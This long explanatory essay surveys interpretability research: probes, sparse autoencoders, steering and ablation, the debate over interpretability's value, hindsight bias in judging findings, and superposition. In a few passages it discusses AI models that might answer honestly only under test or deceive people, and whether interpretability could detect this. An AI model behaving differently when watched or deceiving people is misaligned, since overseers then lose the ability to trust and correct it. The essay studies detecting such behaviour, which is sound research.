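# Interpretability findings that changed what alignment researchers believe: the track record

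## What interpretability is and why it was expected to change minds

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal activity and weights produce its behaviour. The weights are adjustable numbers, billions of them in a modern language model. A training procedure adjusts them slightly, over many examples, to improve the network's output. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts this with ordinary software, where a feature such as tipping the driver in a food delivery app exists because a programmer put it there. A language model picks up French during training, and the engineers who ran the training can't tell from their code how that ability works.

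People who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend, have many disagreements that can't be settled by observing a model's behaviour. For example, a model that answers honestly in a test might answer honestly everywhere, or only when there are signs of a test, and the transcript would look the same either way. Interpretability was of particular interest to them because examining the computation itself might settle some of these disagreements.

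### From text to activations

Language models take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and output a probability for each token that could come next. In between, the model keeps a long list of numbers for every token, which each layer of the network updates. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the two parts of a layer in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the numbers for "bank" can reflect a "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then processes each position separately and is the layer's main means of detecting properties of the text. Each part takes the list as input and adds its result back in, so at any depth the list is the sum of the earlier layers' contributions. Researchers call this sum the residual stream.

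A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. At a given layer and token, they form a vector, x, with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as "this text is French". The field has no agreed definition of the word, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. Their definition covers properties of the input that most people would recognise, and a wider usage also includes properties of the model's own state.

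A feature is often a direction, meaning a vector d such that the further x points along d, the more strongly the network represents the property. One simple way to find a direction for French is to run French sentences and their Japanese translations through the model, average the activations for each language at one layer, and subtract the Japanese average from the French one. Since the sentences mean the same things, most of what is left should be the difference between the two languages, including their scripts. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) build vectors this way from a collection of parallel translations in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*.

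A probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. To train a probe for French, a researcher labels sentences as French or not French, and the probe finds the weighted sum of activations that best separates the two groups. Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for more than 100 properties, including the language of European Parliament documents, in seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They limited the number of neurons (single units of an MLP) each probe could use to see where the information was located.

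Sparse autoencoders need no labels. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + b

Here M is much larger than the number of dimensions of x, b is a constant, and training keeps nearly all of the f's at zero for any one token. Each dictionary entry is called a latent, and researchers have to work out after training what a latent represents, if anything. Deng and colleagues looked for latents specific to one language by taking each latent's average activation on text in that language and subtracting its average over nine others. For most languages, one latent scored far higher than the rest. These latents respond to more than vocabulary. When a Spanish phrase precedes a French noun, the French latent's activation on that noun falls and the Spanish latent's rises.

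The remaining two tools change the activations while the model is running. Steering adds a direction d to the activation x. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives the formula as x + αzd, applied at every token, where z is the highest value the latent reaches on a body of multilingual text and α sets the strength. With a positive α and the French direction, a model may continue an English prompt in French. Subtracting the direction suppresses French.

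Ablating a direction d of length one replaces an activation x with x − (x·d)d. This removes the part of x that lies along d and leaves the rest, so later layers can't use the removed part. Deng and colleagues ablated the two latents most closely tied to French and measured the loss, a score for how badly the model predicts the next token. They repeated this for other languages and at each layer. The loss rose much more on text in the target language than on text in the others, although the size of the effect varied a good deal between layers. *LangFIR* (2026) reports the same pattern for Portuguese, German, Polish and Chinese in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using one set of sentences to find the latents and a separate set to test them.

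### Reading a property and changing it

A probe that detects French with high accuracy shows that activations and language are correlated. One of the two weaknesses of this evidence is that it depends on the choice of examples. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a researcher who averages activations over whole sentences can't tell whether a probe for French has found a feature for French or one for French nouns or French verbs. They also note that if all the names in the data belong either to politicians or to people outside politics, a probe for politicians may have found a feature for anything political.

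The other, more basic weakness is that information can be present in the activations without influencing the output. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a survey by researchers from many of the field's groups, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) warn that probes detect correlations, and that the variables they find may not have a causal role in the network.

Steering and ablation supply causal evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) describes this using terms from the study of causation: the input is a cause, the output is an effect, and the components in between are mediators through which the input produces the output. The researcher keeps the text fixed and changes a single mediator. If the output changes, the change came through that mediator. An intervention is stronger evidence than a probe because a probe can't rule out components that merely correlate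 with French.

Removing a component to see what it does can still mislead. In six of the layers that Deng and colleagues examined, the second most French latent was also one of the two most Spanish ones, so removing it noticeably hurt the model's performance on Spanish. A researcher who tested only French text would have missed this. They also found that in some layers, removing two French latents together raised the loss on French by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Components that have little effect when removed one at a time may therefore all still matter.

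After removing a component, researchers also have to decide what to call it. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), the participants argued about a "French neuron" that Gurnee's team had found. Buck Shlegeris suggested that it might do something inexplicable that it happens to do only on French text. Greenblatt added that a model probably has many such neurons and that they can't all have the same job. Neel Nanda, who had worked on the original study, largely agreed. He noted that the team had tested the neuron only on parliamentary text, and that the model had several French neurons, some of which mattered far more than others. He still took the neuron as a sign that models have more structure than a random network would.

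An ablation doesn't settle this dispute. If the neuron handles the agreement of French adjectives, removing it would raise the loss on French but not on Japanese, and the same would happen if the neuron represents "this is French".

Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, raised a deeper version of the worry in a comment on the same dialogue. His example is a network that draws animals. Its first half turns the request into fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length, and its second half draws whatever those numbers describe. A sparse autoencoder trained on the second half might well find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", because the training data contain giraffes and elephants. But the second half doesn't use the concept of a giraffe. Given suitable numbers, it will draw a unicorn, even if there were none in its training data. Removing the "giraffe"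 direction would presumably still spoil the drawings of giraffes, so the researcher would have a causal result but a wrong idea of how the network draws.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, replied that a language model, unlike the animal network, can do an enormous number of different tasks but does roughly one at a time, which makes a description in terms of sparse parts more natural. Sam Marks described a partial test in which he and two collaborators trained sparse autoencoders on a small language model and on a copy with randomised weights. The latents from the random copy looked much worse, and even the best of them only tracked particular tokens. So the structure of the text isn't enough by itself to produce convincing latents. The test doesn't show whether the trained network computes with the variables that the latents pick out.

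### The argument over looking inside

Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* collects 19 arguments he had heard for the field. They range from auditing a finished model for deception to the simple idea that understanding a black box is almost certain to be useful.

In August 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through the list in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023) and rejected most of it. Whatever one wants to do with interpretability, he wrote, "it is probably better to do it without it". Segerie taught AI safety courses and had come to regret steering many students into interpretability.

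Charbel-Raphaël argued from examples. Nanda had claimed that interpretability would help predict future systems, and had cited induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated pattern (after "A B", a second "A" leads to "B"). These heads form abruptly in training, which suggests that models can gain abilities abruptly. Charbel-Raphaël replied that researchers could already see the abrupt gain without looking inside the model, from the loss curve and from tests in which the model had to copy random tokens. Looking inside added only that the heads appear at the same moment. He made a similar point about grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. Researchers had observed grokking before they explained it. He asked whether anyone knew of a counterexample.

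On deception he was harsher. If Google DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, he thought, ordinary prompting would be the likelier method of discovery. A latent for guns doesn't tell anyone whether a system is dangerous or can merely recognise a gun. And a deceptive model might contain no plan to deceive, if the plan would only form once an opportunity arose. He preferred to attack models with hostile prompts, to build small deceptive models on purpose and study those, and to monitor the reasoning that models write out in English. None of these requires a theory of the network's internals. He also counted the cost in people: at one training programme in June 2023, 14 of 16 research projects were on interpretability. (He has since graded his own claims and softened several.)

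One reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Against almost every theory of impact of interpretability* complained that the post asserted the value of the alternatives more than it argued for it. The complaint is fair, at least for the closing list of recommendations. The examples about prediction are more specific, and they don't depend on whether the other projects were good.

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to this whole way of reasoning. In a comment under Charbel-Raphaël's post, he called interpretability the "clear best bet" for a more principled understanding of how deep learning works, and said that this was enough to recommend it. He argued that nobody could have listed the useful applications of electricity before anyone knew what it was, and that Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. He thought alignment researchers reasoned too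 much backwards from the end they want and too little forwards from whatever helps them understand the world. He did agree that too many junior researchers were probably going into the field. Charbel-Raphaël's post had already answered this type of argument. In response to the item on Nanda's list about understanding a black box, he wrote that funding and other resources are limited, so work on understanding has to compete with other work.

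Bushnaq described a more definite hope in a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël that September, *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*. He wants a science of minds. Alignment researchers talk constantly about goals without knowing what kind of mathematical object a goal is or how to edit one. Nobody can write "make me a copy of a strawberry and don't destroy the world" in code, partly because nobody knows how to express a fuzzy concept such as "strawberry" in code. Yet GPT-4 seems to handle such concepts all the time. Theories about goals and concepts need to be tested against something, and he thinks the inside of a working network is the best thing available. He doesn't expect to find a component labelled "lying". He compares the present state of the field to early quantum mechanics, which had little use until people had worked it out, and then led to lasers and atomic bombs.

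Bushnaq gives a reason to expect that a language model contains something simple enough to understand. He compares GPT-3 with a polynomial that has the same number of parameters, 175 billion. Fitted to text from the internet, the polynomial would reproduce that text but fail on anything new, because it would be little more than a lookup table. GPT-3 can handle new text, so by standard results in learning theory, the function it computes must be much simpler than its parameter count suggests and have a shorter description. He calls it an additional leap of faith to expect that description to look like an algorithm with separate steps. Charbel-Raphaël said Bushnaq's argument was probably one of the best for the feasibility of interpretability he had ever heard, but he wasn't persuaded. He thought a short description might still be one that no human can follow, and a model might have no clear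 goal to find. It still seemed easier to him to break a task into small steps and monitor each one.

Neither the two men nor the field reached agreement. Two years later, Potts (2025) wrote in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the success stories were multiplying fast, but that he and his colleagues were still used to responses ranging from scepticism to dismissal.

These positions predict different histories. If Charbel-Raphaël is right, then wherever interpretability changed alignment researchers' minds, a behavioural experiment should have shown the same thing earlier, or could have shown it with fewer resources. If Ngo is right, some valuable results won't appear on anyone's list. Bushnaq's view is the hardest to test against the record, because he thinks most published interpretability is bad and doesn't count it as the science he has in mind.

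## How to tell a changed belief from a confirmed one

Checking these predictions against the record requires a rule for deciding when a finding changed somebody's mind. The paper alone is rarely enough to tell. The same result can look like a discovery in the abstract and like common sense in the comments, so a count of belief-changing findings depends a good deal on whether the person counting read the abstract or the comments.

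### Four kinds of finding

A reversal is a finding that moved people from one stated view to the opposite one. If there is no record of anyone holding the first view, the finding may still be important, but it doesn't count as a reversal.

A finding counts as a settled question if it decided a matter on which people had been openly uncertain or divided. Many of them may have had no firm view to change.

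A finding adds a mechanism when it explains how something happens that people already believed was happening. Induction heads are an example if Charbel-Raphaël is right that researchers had already noticed, from models' behavior alone, that copying improves abruptly.

A confirmation left a view where it was and only made its holders surer.

Findings that add a mechanism are worth separating from confirmations, even though neither changes anyone's mind about whether something happens, because people disagree about how valuable the mechanisms are. A critic like Charbel-Raphaël thinks finding the mechanism behind a known behaviour achieves too little for the effort, while Ngo sees it as much of the point. Keeping the two separate lets either of them weigh the findings by his own standard.

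Whether a finding changed a belief or confirmed it also depends on who held the belief. The same finding may change the minds of people who thought language models were little more than autocomplete and confirm what everyone at the laboratory that ran the experiment already believed.

### One result and two readers

A small calculation shows how far the starting point matters. Suppose an experiment looks for signs that a language model plans ahead. If models do plan, the experiment has an 80% chance of finding such signs. If they don't, it still has a 10% chance, because methods misfire. The experiment finds the signs. By Bayes' rule, a reader who gave planning a probability p beforehand should now give it

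0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p)).

A reader who starts at 30% ends at 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.07), or about 77%. She has moved by 47 points and now believes something she used to doubt. A reader who starts at 95% ends at 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.005), or about 99%, and may see little value in the finding because it moved her by only four points.

Yet both readers received the same evidence. The result is eight times as likely if models plan as it is if they don't, so it multiplies each reader's odds by eight, from 3 to 7 up to 24 to 7 for the doubter and from 19 to 1 up to 152 to 1 for the believer. Equally strong evidence can therefore change people's minds by different amounts. If the two readers had been arguing in public beforehand, the paper would come close to settling a question. If everyone had already been at 95%, the same paper would confirm what they believed.

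An experiment can be a real test of a belief even if the result barely changes it. If the experiment had found nothing, the believer would have dropped from 95% to about 81%, a much bigger change than the one the actual result produced, and the doubter would have dropped to about 9%.

Readers can also dispute the 10%. A third reader might start at 30% too, but distrust the method and expect it to find signs of planning 60% of the time in a model that doesn't plan. He would end at about 36%. Bushnaq's example of the animal-drawing network gives one reason for this distrust. So a critic may be unmoved by a finding because he already believed it or because he doubts the experiment, and the finding is a confirmation only in the first case.

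### Less confusion without a change of sides

Some of the hopes for interpretability are about reducing confusion rather than changing beliefs. Bushnaq complained that nobody knows what kind of object a goal is, and someone who doesn't know that has no view to reverse. So reduced confusion needs its own definition. A finding reduces confusion if it lets people predict something they couldn't predict before, or ask a precise question they couldn't ask before.

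Philosophical work on interpretability supports the first half. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take up the idea that understanding a set of observations means having an explanation that compresses them and can predict new ones. In their example of compression, someone who knows a pendulum's equation and starting position doesn't need a list of its positions over time. They also require that an explanation of a network be falsifiable, which rules out explanations that would fit whatever the network did.

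Induction heads pass this test, although they didn't change anyone's mind about whether models can copy. Someone who knows about the heads can predict that ablating them will make a model worse at repeating random tokens, and can then check that prediction.

The discovery of the "French neuron" by Gurnee's team led to a dispute over what the neuron represents. Nobody could have asked that question before the discovery, and no one in the dispute had to abandon a view to ask it.

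A reversal can also leave people more confused. If an experiment refutes the standard account of some behaviour without suggesting another, people have changed their minds but can predict less than they thought they could.

Successful predictions are limited evidence for an explanation of a model, because an explanation can predict every answer and still be wrong about how the model reaches it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's as well. Correct predictions about what an intervention inside the model will do are therefore stronger evidence than correct predictions about ordinary outputs.

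### What to ask of each case

The first thing to look for is a dated record of the earlier view, such as a paper, blog post or comment thread. Charbel-Raphaël's post is useful even to people who think it mistaken, because it publicly records his view of how a laboratory would probably catch a deceptive model. A statement that something "was widely assumed" is much weaker evidence when it appears in the introduction to the paper that refutes the assumption, because the paper seems more important if the assumption was common.

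The next question is whose view it was. "Alignment researchers" covers people who train models, people who prove theorems and people who mostly write about policy, and they don't all believe the same things. A quotation from one researcher shows only what that person thought.

It also matters which evidence changed people's minds. Often a behavioural experiment and one on the model's internals appear in the same paper, or a few months apart, and the internal one gets the credit because its figures are more striking. If people had already changed their minds when the internal evidence arrived, it can at most have added a mechanism. If they hadn't, one should still ask whether an easier behavioural experiment would have changed their minds.

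Another sign of a changed belief is a change in conduct, since anyone can say "this updated me a lot." Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes such a change. The company's interpretability team had predicted that a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder latents would hold up better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data, because a classifier that people can interpret should be more robust. This turned out to be mostly false. After similarly poor results on other tasks, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though it still thinks they are good for discovering things nobody was looking for. This is strong evidence of changed conduct but weaker evidence of what the team believed beforehand, because it states its prediction in the same document that reports the failure. The team also changed its mind because of how well a tool performed,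 not because it learned a new fact about what models contain.

The final test is whether the change survived later work. Early results in this field often come from one model and one kind of text, as the French neuron result did. If a finding changed researchers' minds one year and a failed replication changed them back the next, the finding belongs in the history but shouldn't count as a correction.

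### Remembering what one used to think

Telling a changed belief from a confirmed one would be easier if people could accurately report what they believed before a result came out. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003; a reprint of a 1975 psychology paper) gives reason to doubt that they can.

Fischhoff had students read a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event and assign probabilities to four possible outcomes. One account described the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, without saying who won. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had happened, with a different outcome for each group, only one of which was true. In one version of the experiment, students who weren't told an outcome gave a British victory an average probability of 34%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Six such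 experiments tested four outcomes each, and in all 24 comparisons students gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened. The average increase was 10.8 percentage points.

The students may simply have learned something, and sometimes that is the right explanation. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. After two draws of each colour, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance that the one after it is also blue should be a little higher. Likewise, a person who discovers that planning was easy to detect may correctly conclude that it was always more detectable than she had thought.

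But learning doesn't excuse the errors students made in Fischhoff's later tasks. He gave 80 new students an ending and told them to answer as they would have without it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points higher than students who had never seen an ending. Another 94 students had to guess the answers of people who didn't know the outcome. Those who knew an ending guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who didn't. Saying what researchers believed in 2022 is a very similar task.

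The doubter in the planning example shows the effect of a shift that size. She put 30% on planning, so she should have given the experiment a 31% chance of finding signs of it (0.24 + 0.07). With 10.8 points added, she would recall having given it about 42%. Someone who works backwards from that figure will infer a prior of about 45% on planning and understate how much she doubted it.

The endings also changed which details seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Readers given no ending rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while those who believed the British had won rated it 5.78. Anyone who searches old forum threads for early signs of a later finding can be affected in the same way. They will nearly always find a comment that anticipated it, and that comment will look far more prominent now than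 it did among the forty that anticipated something else.

People also misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Mao. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their answers. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened, and lower ones to events they thought hadn't. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a replication study, describes a 2023 experiment by Groß and colleagues in which learning the true values of some objects was enough to distort people's memory of their earlier estimates for other objects in the same domain. Similarly, keeping up with the field may distort an alignment researcher's memory of her old opinion, even if she never read the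 paper in question.

For scientific results in particular, the classic study is Slovic and Fischhoff's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* (1977). People read descriptions of experiments, and those who also saw the results tended to think they had known all along what the experiments would find.

FORRT's public atlas of replications lists one success and two failures for Fischhoff's paper, in the entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), had 431 participants in Brazil. It found no significant difference in its main comparisons and a pooled effect of only 0.12. The other failure dates from 2024. Both failures also looked at depressive symptoms, so they may not be independent. For the work on scientific results,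 FORRT lists a successful replication, again by Chen and colleagues, with an effect of 0.40. But in *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments of their own on research findings and saw little sign of the bias. They suspect they had removed it by accident, because they had asked every participant to explain how the study might have come out differently.

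The ten-point figure is a rough estimate from students who had nothing at stake. Researchers recalling their past opinions about their own field could do better or worse. The evidence does support preferring dated documents to recollections, even sincere ones.

### Why authors and readers disagree about surprise

Hindsight makes results look obvious, but authors have reason to present them as surprising. Slovic and Fischhoff noted that psychologists were under growing pressure to show their work was informative, and that outsiders judge this by whether the results surprised them. Reviewers apply much the same test to machine learning papers.

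An author's surprise may be real, as when Anthropic's researchers reported being surprised that a model plans its rhymes, but it shows only what the author expected. We also can't expect authors' exaggeration and readers' hindsight to cancel out, because they appear in different sources. Abstracts make too many findings look like reversals, and what people say a year later makes too many look like confirmations.

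Telling a changed belief from a confirmed one requires a forecast made before the result. *Predict science to improve science* (DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt, 2019) argues that researchers across science judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what people believed beforehand or how much their beliefs changed afterwards. Interpretability papers seldom include such a record, although the team that discovered emergent misalignment did survey experts before publishing.

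### Collecting predictions before publication

As a remedy, DellaVigna and colleagues propose asking people to forecast a study's results before they are known. On their Social Science Prediction Platform, a research team describes its study and posts a survey that takes five to fifteen minutes. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms*, most forecasters are expected to be researchers, and the team can either wait and compare the forecasts with its data or look at them earlier and change what it measures. Chris Blattman, who ran a ten-year follow-up of a successful anti-violence programme, says on the platform's website that both the forecasts and the results surprised his team, and that the forecasts helped show why the findings mattered.

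Advance forecasts are particularly useful for null results. A study that finds no effect seems uninteresting when compared with the usual assumption of no effect, but if the average expert had forecast a large effect, the same result shows that the field was wrong.

DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, analysed 53,298 forecasts of experimental effects for 100 projects, 66 of which had results. Forecasters overestimated the effects on average, but the average forecast still predicted effect sizes fairly well. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people. Expertise in the field made no difference, and more confident forecasters were less accurate.

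An earlier study, *Predicting Experimental Results* (DellaVigna and Pope, 2018), had a similar result for groups and individuals. It asked 208 academic experts to forecast how 15 incentives, some of them financial, would affect people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Citations, academic rank and field didn't predict accuracy. As a group, the experts were better than non-experts at predicting the size of the effects but no better at ranking the incentives. More confident forecasters were slightly more accurate, mainly among the non-experts, which conflicts with the later result.

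The value of expertise seems to depend on whether experts are compared with simple models or with the public. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) re-examined five forecasting studies and reached the conclusion in its title. In *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues (2026) compared how well 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an education experiment, and the economists were far more accurate.

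These studies cover economics and psychology, so their numbers may not carry over to research on neural networks. If they do, even roughly, the field's average opinion would be worth knowing, but a few surviving blog posts can't supply it, because people who write posts about a question tend to feel strongly about it. A famous researcher's failure to foresee a result wouldn't show much, because individual experts miss plenty of results. And if interpretability researchers also overestimate effects, many of their genuine surprises should be disappointments, like the one at Google DeepMind.

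It's too late to collect forecasts for findings that are already out. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) reports that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the bias, though they didn't eliminate it, by making people consider how an experiment could have turned out otherwise. This exercise is easy to repeat with an interpretability result. If the planning experiment had found no sign of planning, many readers would have said that a system trained to predict one token at a time obviously doesn't plan. If readers would have called either outcome obvious, the question was open when the experiment began.

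## Superposition: networks represent more features than they have neurons

The most direct way to understand a network would be to record what each of its neurons detects. In March 2020, that looked possible for image models. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reported on thousands of hours spent studying single neurons, mostly in InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories such as breeds of dog. Some early neurons responded to curves at one particular angle. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one such neuron's response gradually faded and the neuron for the next angle began to respond. They also set weights by hand, based on their account of how curve neurons work, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

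*Zoom In* concluded that the typical neuron is understandable, though it said the research community was divided about this. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, welcomed the essay in a post, writing that its claims were concrete and testable enough that people might build a field on them.

Some neurons responded to several unrelated things, and the researchers called them polysemantic. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When the researchers generated images designed to excite it, they got whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so it wasn't responding to some subtle property that cats and cars share. Polysemantic neurons also make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

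Olah and colleagues also traced how one feature came to be mixed up with others. A middle layer of InceptionV1 has a car neuron, which responds to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition, two and a half years before the paper that made the idea famous, and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear in the same place.

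### A network small enough to check

Nobody has a complete list of the features in InceptionV1, so nobody can check whether they outnumber its neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features themselves. Most of the team, which again included Olah, worked at Anthropic.

In their experiment, the input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature. A feature is zero with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the list into a shorter list h of m numbers and then recover the original:

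h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column Wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i in the m-dimensional space. To read feature i back, the network takes the dot product of h with Wᵢ and adds a constant bᵢ, the bias. ReLU then replaces negative results with zero, which gives the output x′ᵢ. Training reduces the sum of Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so errors on more important features add more to the sum.

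The entry of WᵀW in row i and column j is Wᵢ·Wⱼ, which measures how strongly feature j leaks into the reading of feature i. The leakage is zero if all the directions are at right angles to each other, but m dimensions have room for at most m such directions. Any further feature must overlap with others, and the resulting error is called interference.

Mathematicians already knew that without the ReLU, interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so training keeps only the most important features, one per dimension. Elhage and colleagues saw the same result with the ReLU as long as the features were usually active. When they made the features sparser, the network began to store more of them than it had dimensions. In one example, the network had two dimensions for five features of varying importance. With dense features, it stored the two most important at right angles and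 ignored the others. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

### Five features in two dimensions

In the pentagon, five vectors of length one are spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around the circle. If feature 1 has value 1 and the rest are zero, then h equals W₁, and the reading for each feature is the cosine of its angle to W₁. The reading is 1 for feature 1 and 0.31 for its neighbours, features 2 and 5, even though they are absent. For features 3 and 4 it is −0.81, which the ReLU turns into zero.

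A bias of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false readings. It also lowers the true reading to 0.69, which longer vectors can offset. Elhage and colleagues found both adjustments in their trained networks. With vectors about 1.2 long and a bias of about −0.45, a feature with value 1 reads 1 again, but a feature with value 0.5 reads only 0.28.

Some pairs of features can cause worse problems when both are active. The readings below use vectors of length one and a bias of −0.31.

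| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, they reinforce each other, and the network recovers both correctly. But when features 1 and 3 are active together, they nearly cancel each other, and both partly activate feature 2, which lies between them. The output then contains feature 2, which is absent from the input, and misses the two features that are present.

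How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 2% of non-empty inputs contain two or more features. Only about 1% contain a pair that aren't neighbours, so the pentagon can store five features in two dimensions with little loss. If each feature is active half the time, 84% of non-empty inputs contain two or more features and 68% contain a pair that aren't neighbours. When all five are active at once, the vectors cancel completely and the network detects none of them.

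Elhage and colleagues make the same argument for any number of features by splitting the loss according to how many are active. As sparsity approaches 100%, nearly all of the loss that depends on the feature directions comes from inputs with one active feature. For those inputs, the ReLU removes negative interference, so it adds nothing to the loss, and a small negative bias can remove mild positive interference. The linear network can't filter out interference this way, so superposition never lowers its loss.

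### From ignoring a feature to packing it in

The change from ignoring a feature to storing it can be abrupt. Suppose a network without a bias has a single dimension for a main feature of importance 1 and an extra feature of importance I, each active with probability p = 1 − S. If the main feature gets the whole dimension, the network misses the extra one every time it appears, and the average loss is pI/3. If the two features instead point in opposite directions, the network reconstructs either one perfectly when it appears alone. Errors occur only when both are active, which gives an average loss of p²(1 + I)/6.

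Packing in the extra feature gives a lower loss than leaving it out when p, the probability that a feature is active, is below 2I/(1 + I), where I is the extra feature's importance relative to the main one. For an extra feature a tenth as important as the main one, the threshold is about 18%. If the only options for the extra feature's weight are 0 and −1, the best choice switches from 0 to −1 as p falls below the threshold. Greater importance raises the threshold, so an important feature is represented even if it is active fairly often.

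Elhage and colleagues compared such options mathematically and by training ten networks for each combination of sparsity and importance. Both methods produced maps with sharp borders, which they likened to the borders between ice, water and steam. Tom McGrath of DeepMind, an outside researcher invited to comment, solved the two-feature case exactly, again without the bias. He found that the best weights change smoothly in some places, and that a third arrangement, with both features pointing the same way, can be the best when both are common and important. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, reproduced the maps and found that they look quite different when other functions replace the ReLU. So abrupt changes occur in these networks, but where they occur depends on details the experimenters chose.

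The arrangements were tidier than anyone had reason to expect. In a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the researchers calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature gets:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The numerator measures how strongly the network represents feature i. The denominator adds up how much every feature, including i itself, lies along i's direction. Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length one. For the pentagon this gives 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 2/5, as expected for five features sharing two dimensions. In the trained network the fractions clustered at a few values, such as 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs and 2/5 for pentagons. Several of these shapes also solve the problem of spreading mutually repelling points over a sphere.

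Elhage and colleagues thought this looked "too elegant to be true" and was probably at least partly a quirk of the toy model. Neel Nanda agreed, saying in a 2023 interview, The Inside View's *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, that he would bet most of the shapes don't occur in real models. He did expect rarer features to lead to more superposition in real models, as they did in the toy model.

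Real networks compute with features as well as store them, so the researchers also trained a network to calculate the absolute values of 100 features with 40 neurons. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so it would handle only 20 features. When the inputs were sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had neurons and still calculated useful approximations. Many of its neurons responded strongly to one feature and weakly to several others, so anyone who looked only at the inputs that activated such a neuron most would have concluded that it detected a single feature. Researchers had already seen this pattern in language models.

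### What became of checking neurons one by one

Elhage and colleagues cared about superposition mainly because of safety. They wanted to be able to say that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, and they thought the most promising approach was to list every feature in the model. If each neuron represented one feature, researchers could make that list by going through the neurons. They expected the list to include features for deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deception too. They therefore hoped to make a narrower claim, for instance that those features play no part in certain circuits.

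Superposition makes this plan fail at the first step, because a complete list of neurons may leave out features, and nobody knows how many. It also makes simpler methods less reliable. Suppose a researcher compares a model's activations with those from known examples of deception and finds they point in a similar direction. Under superposition, unrelated features overlap too, so the similarity may have nothing to do with deception.

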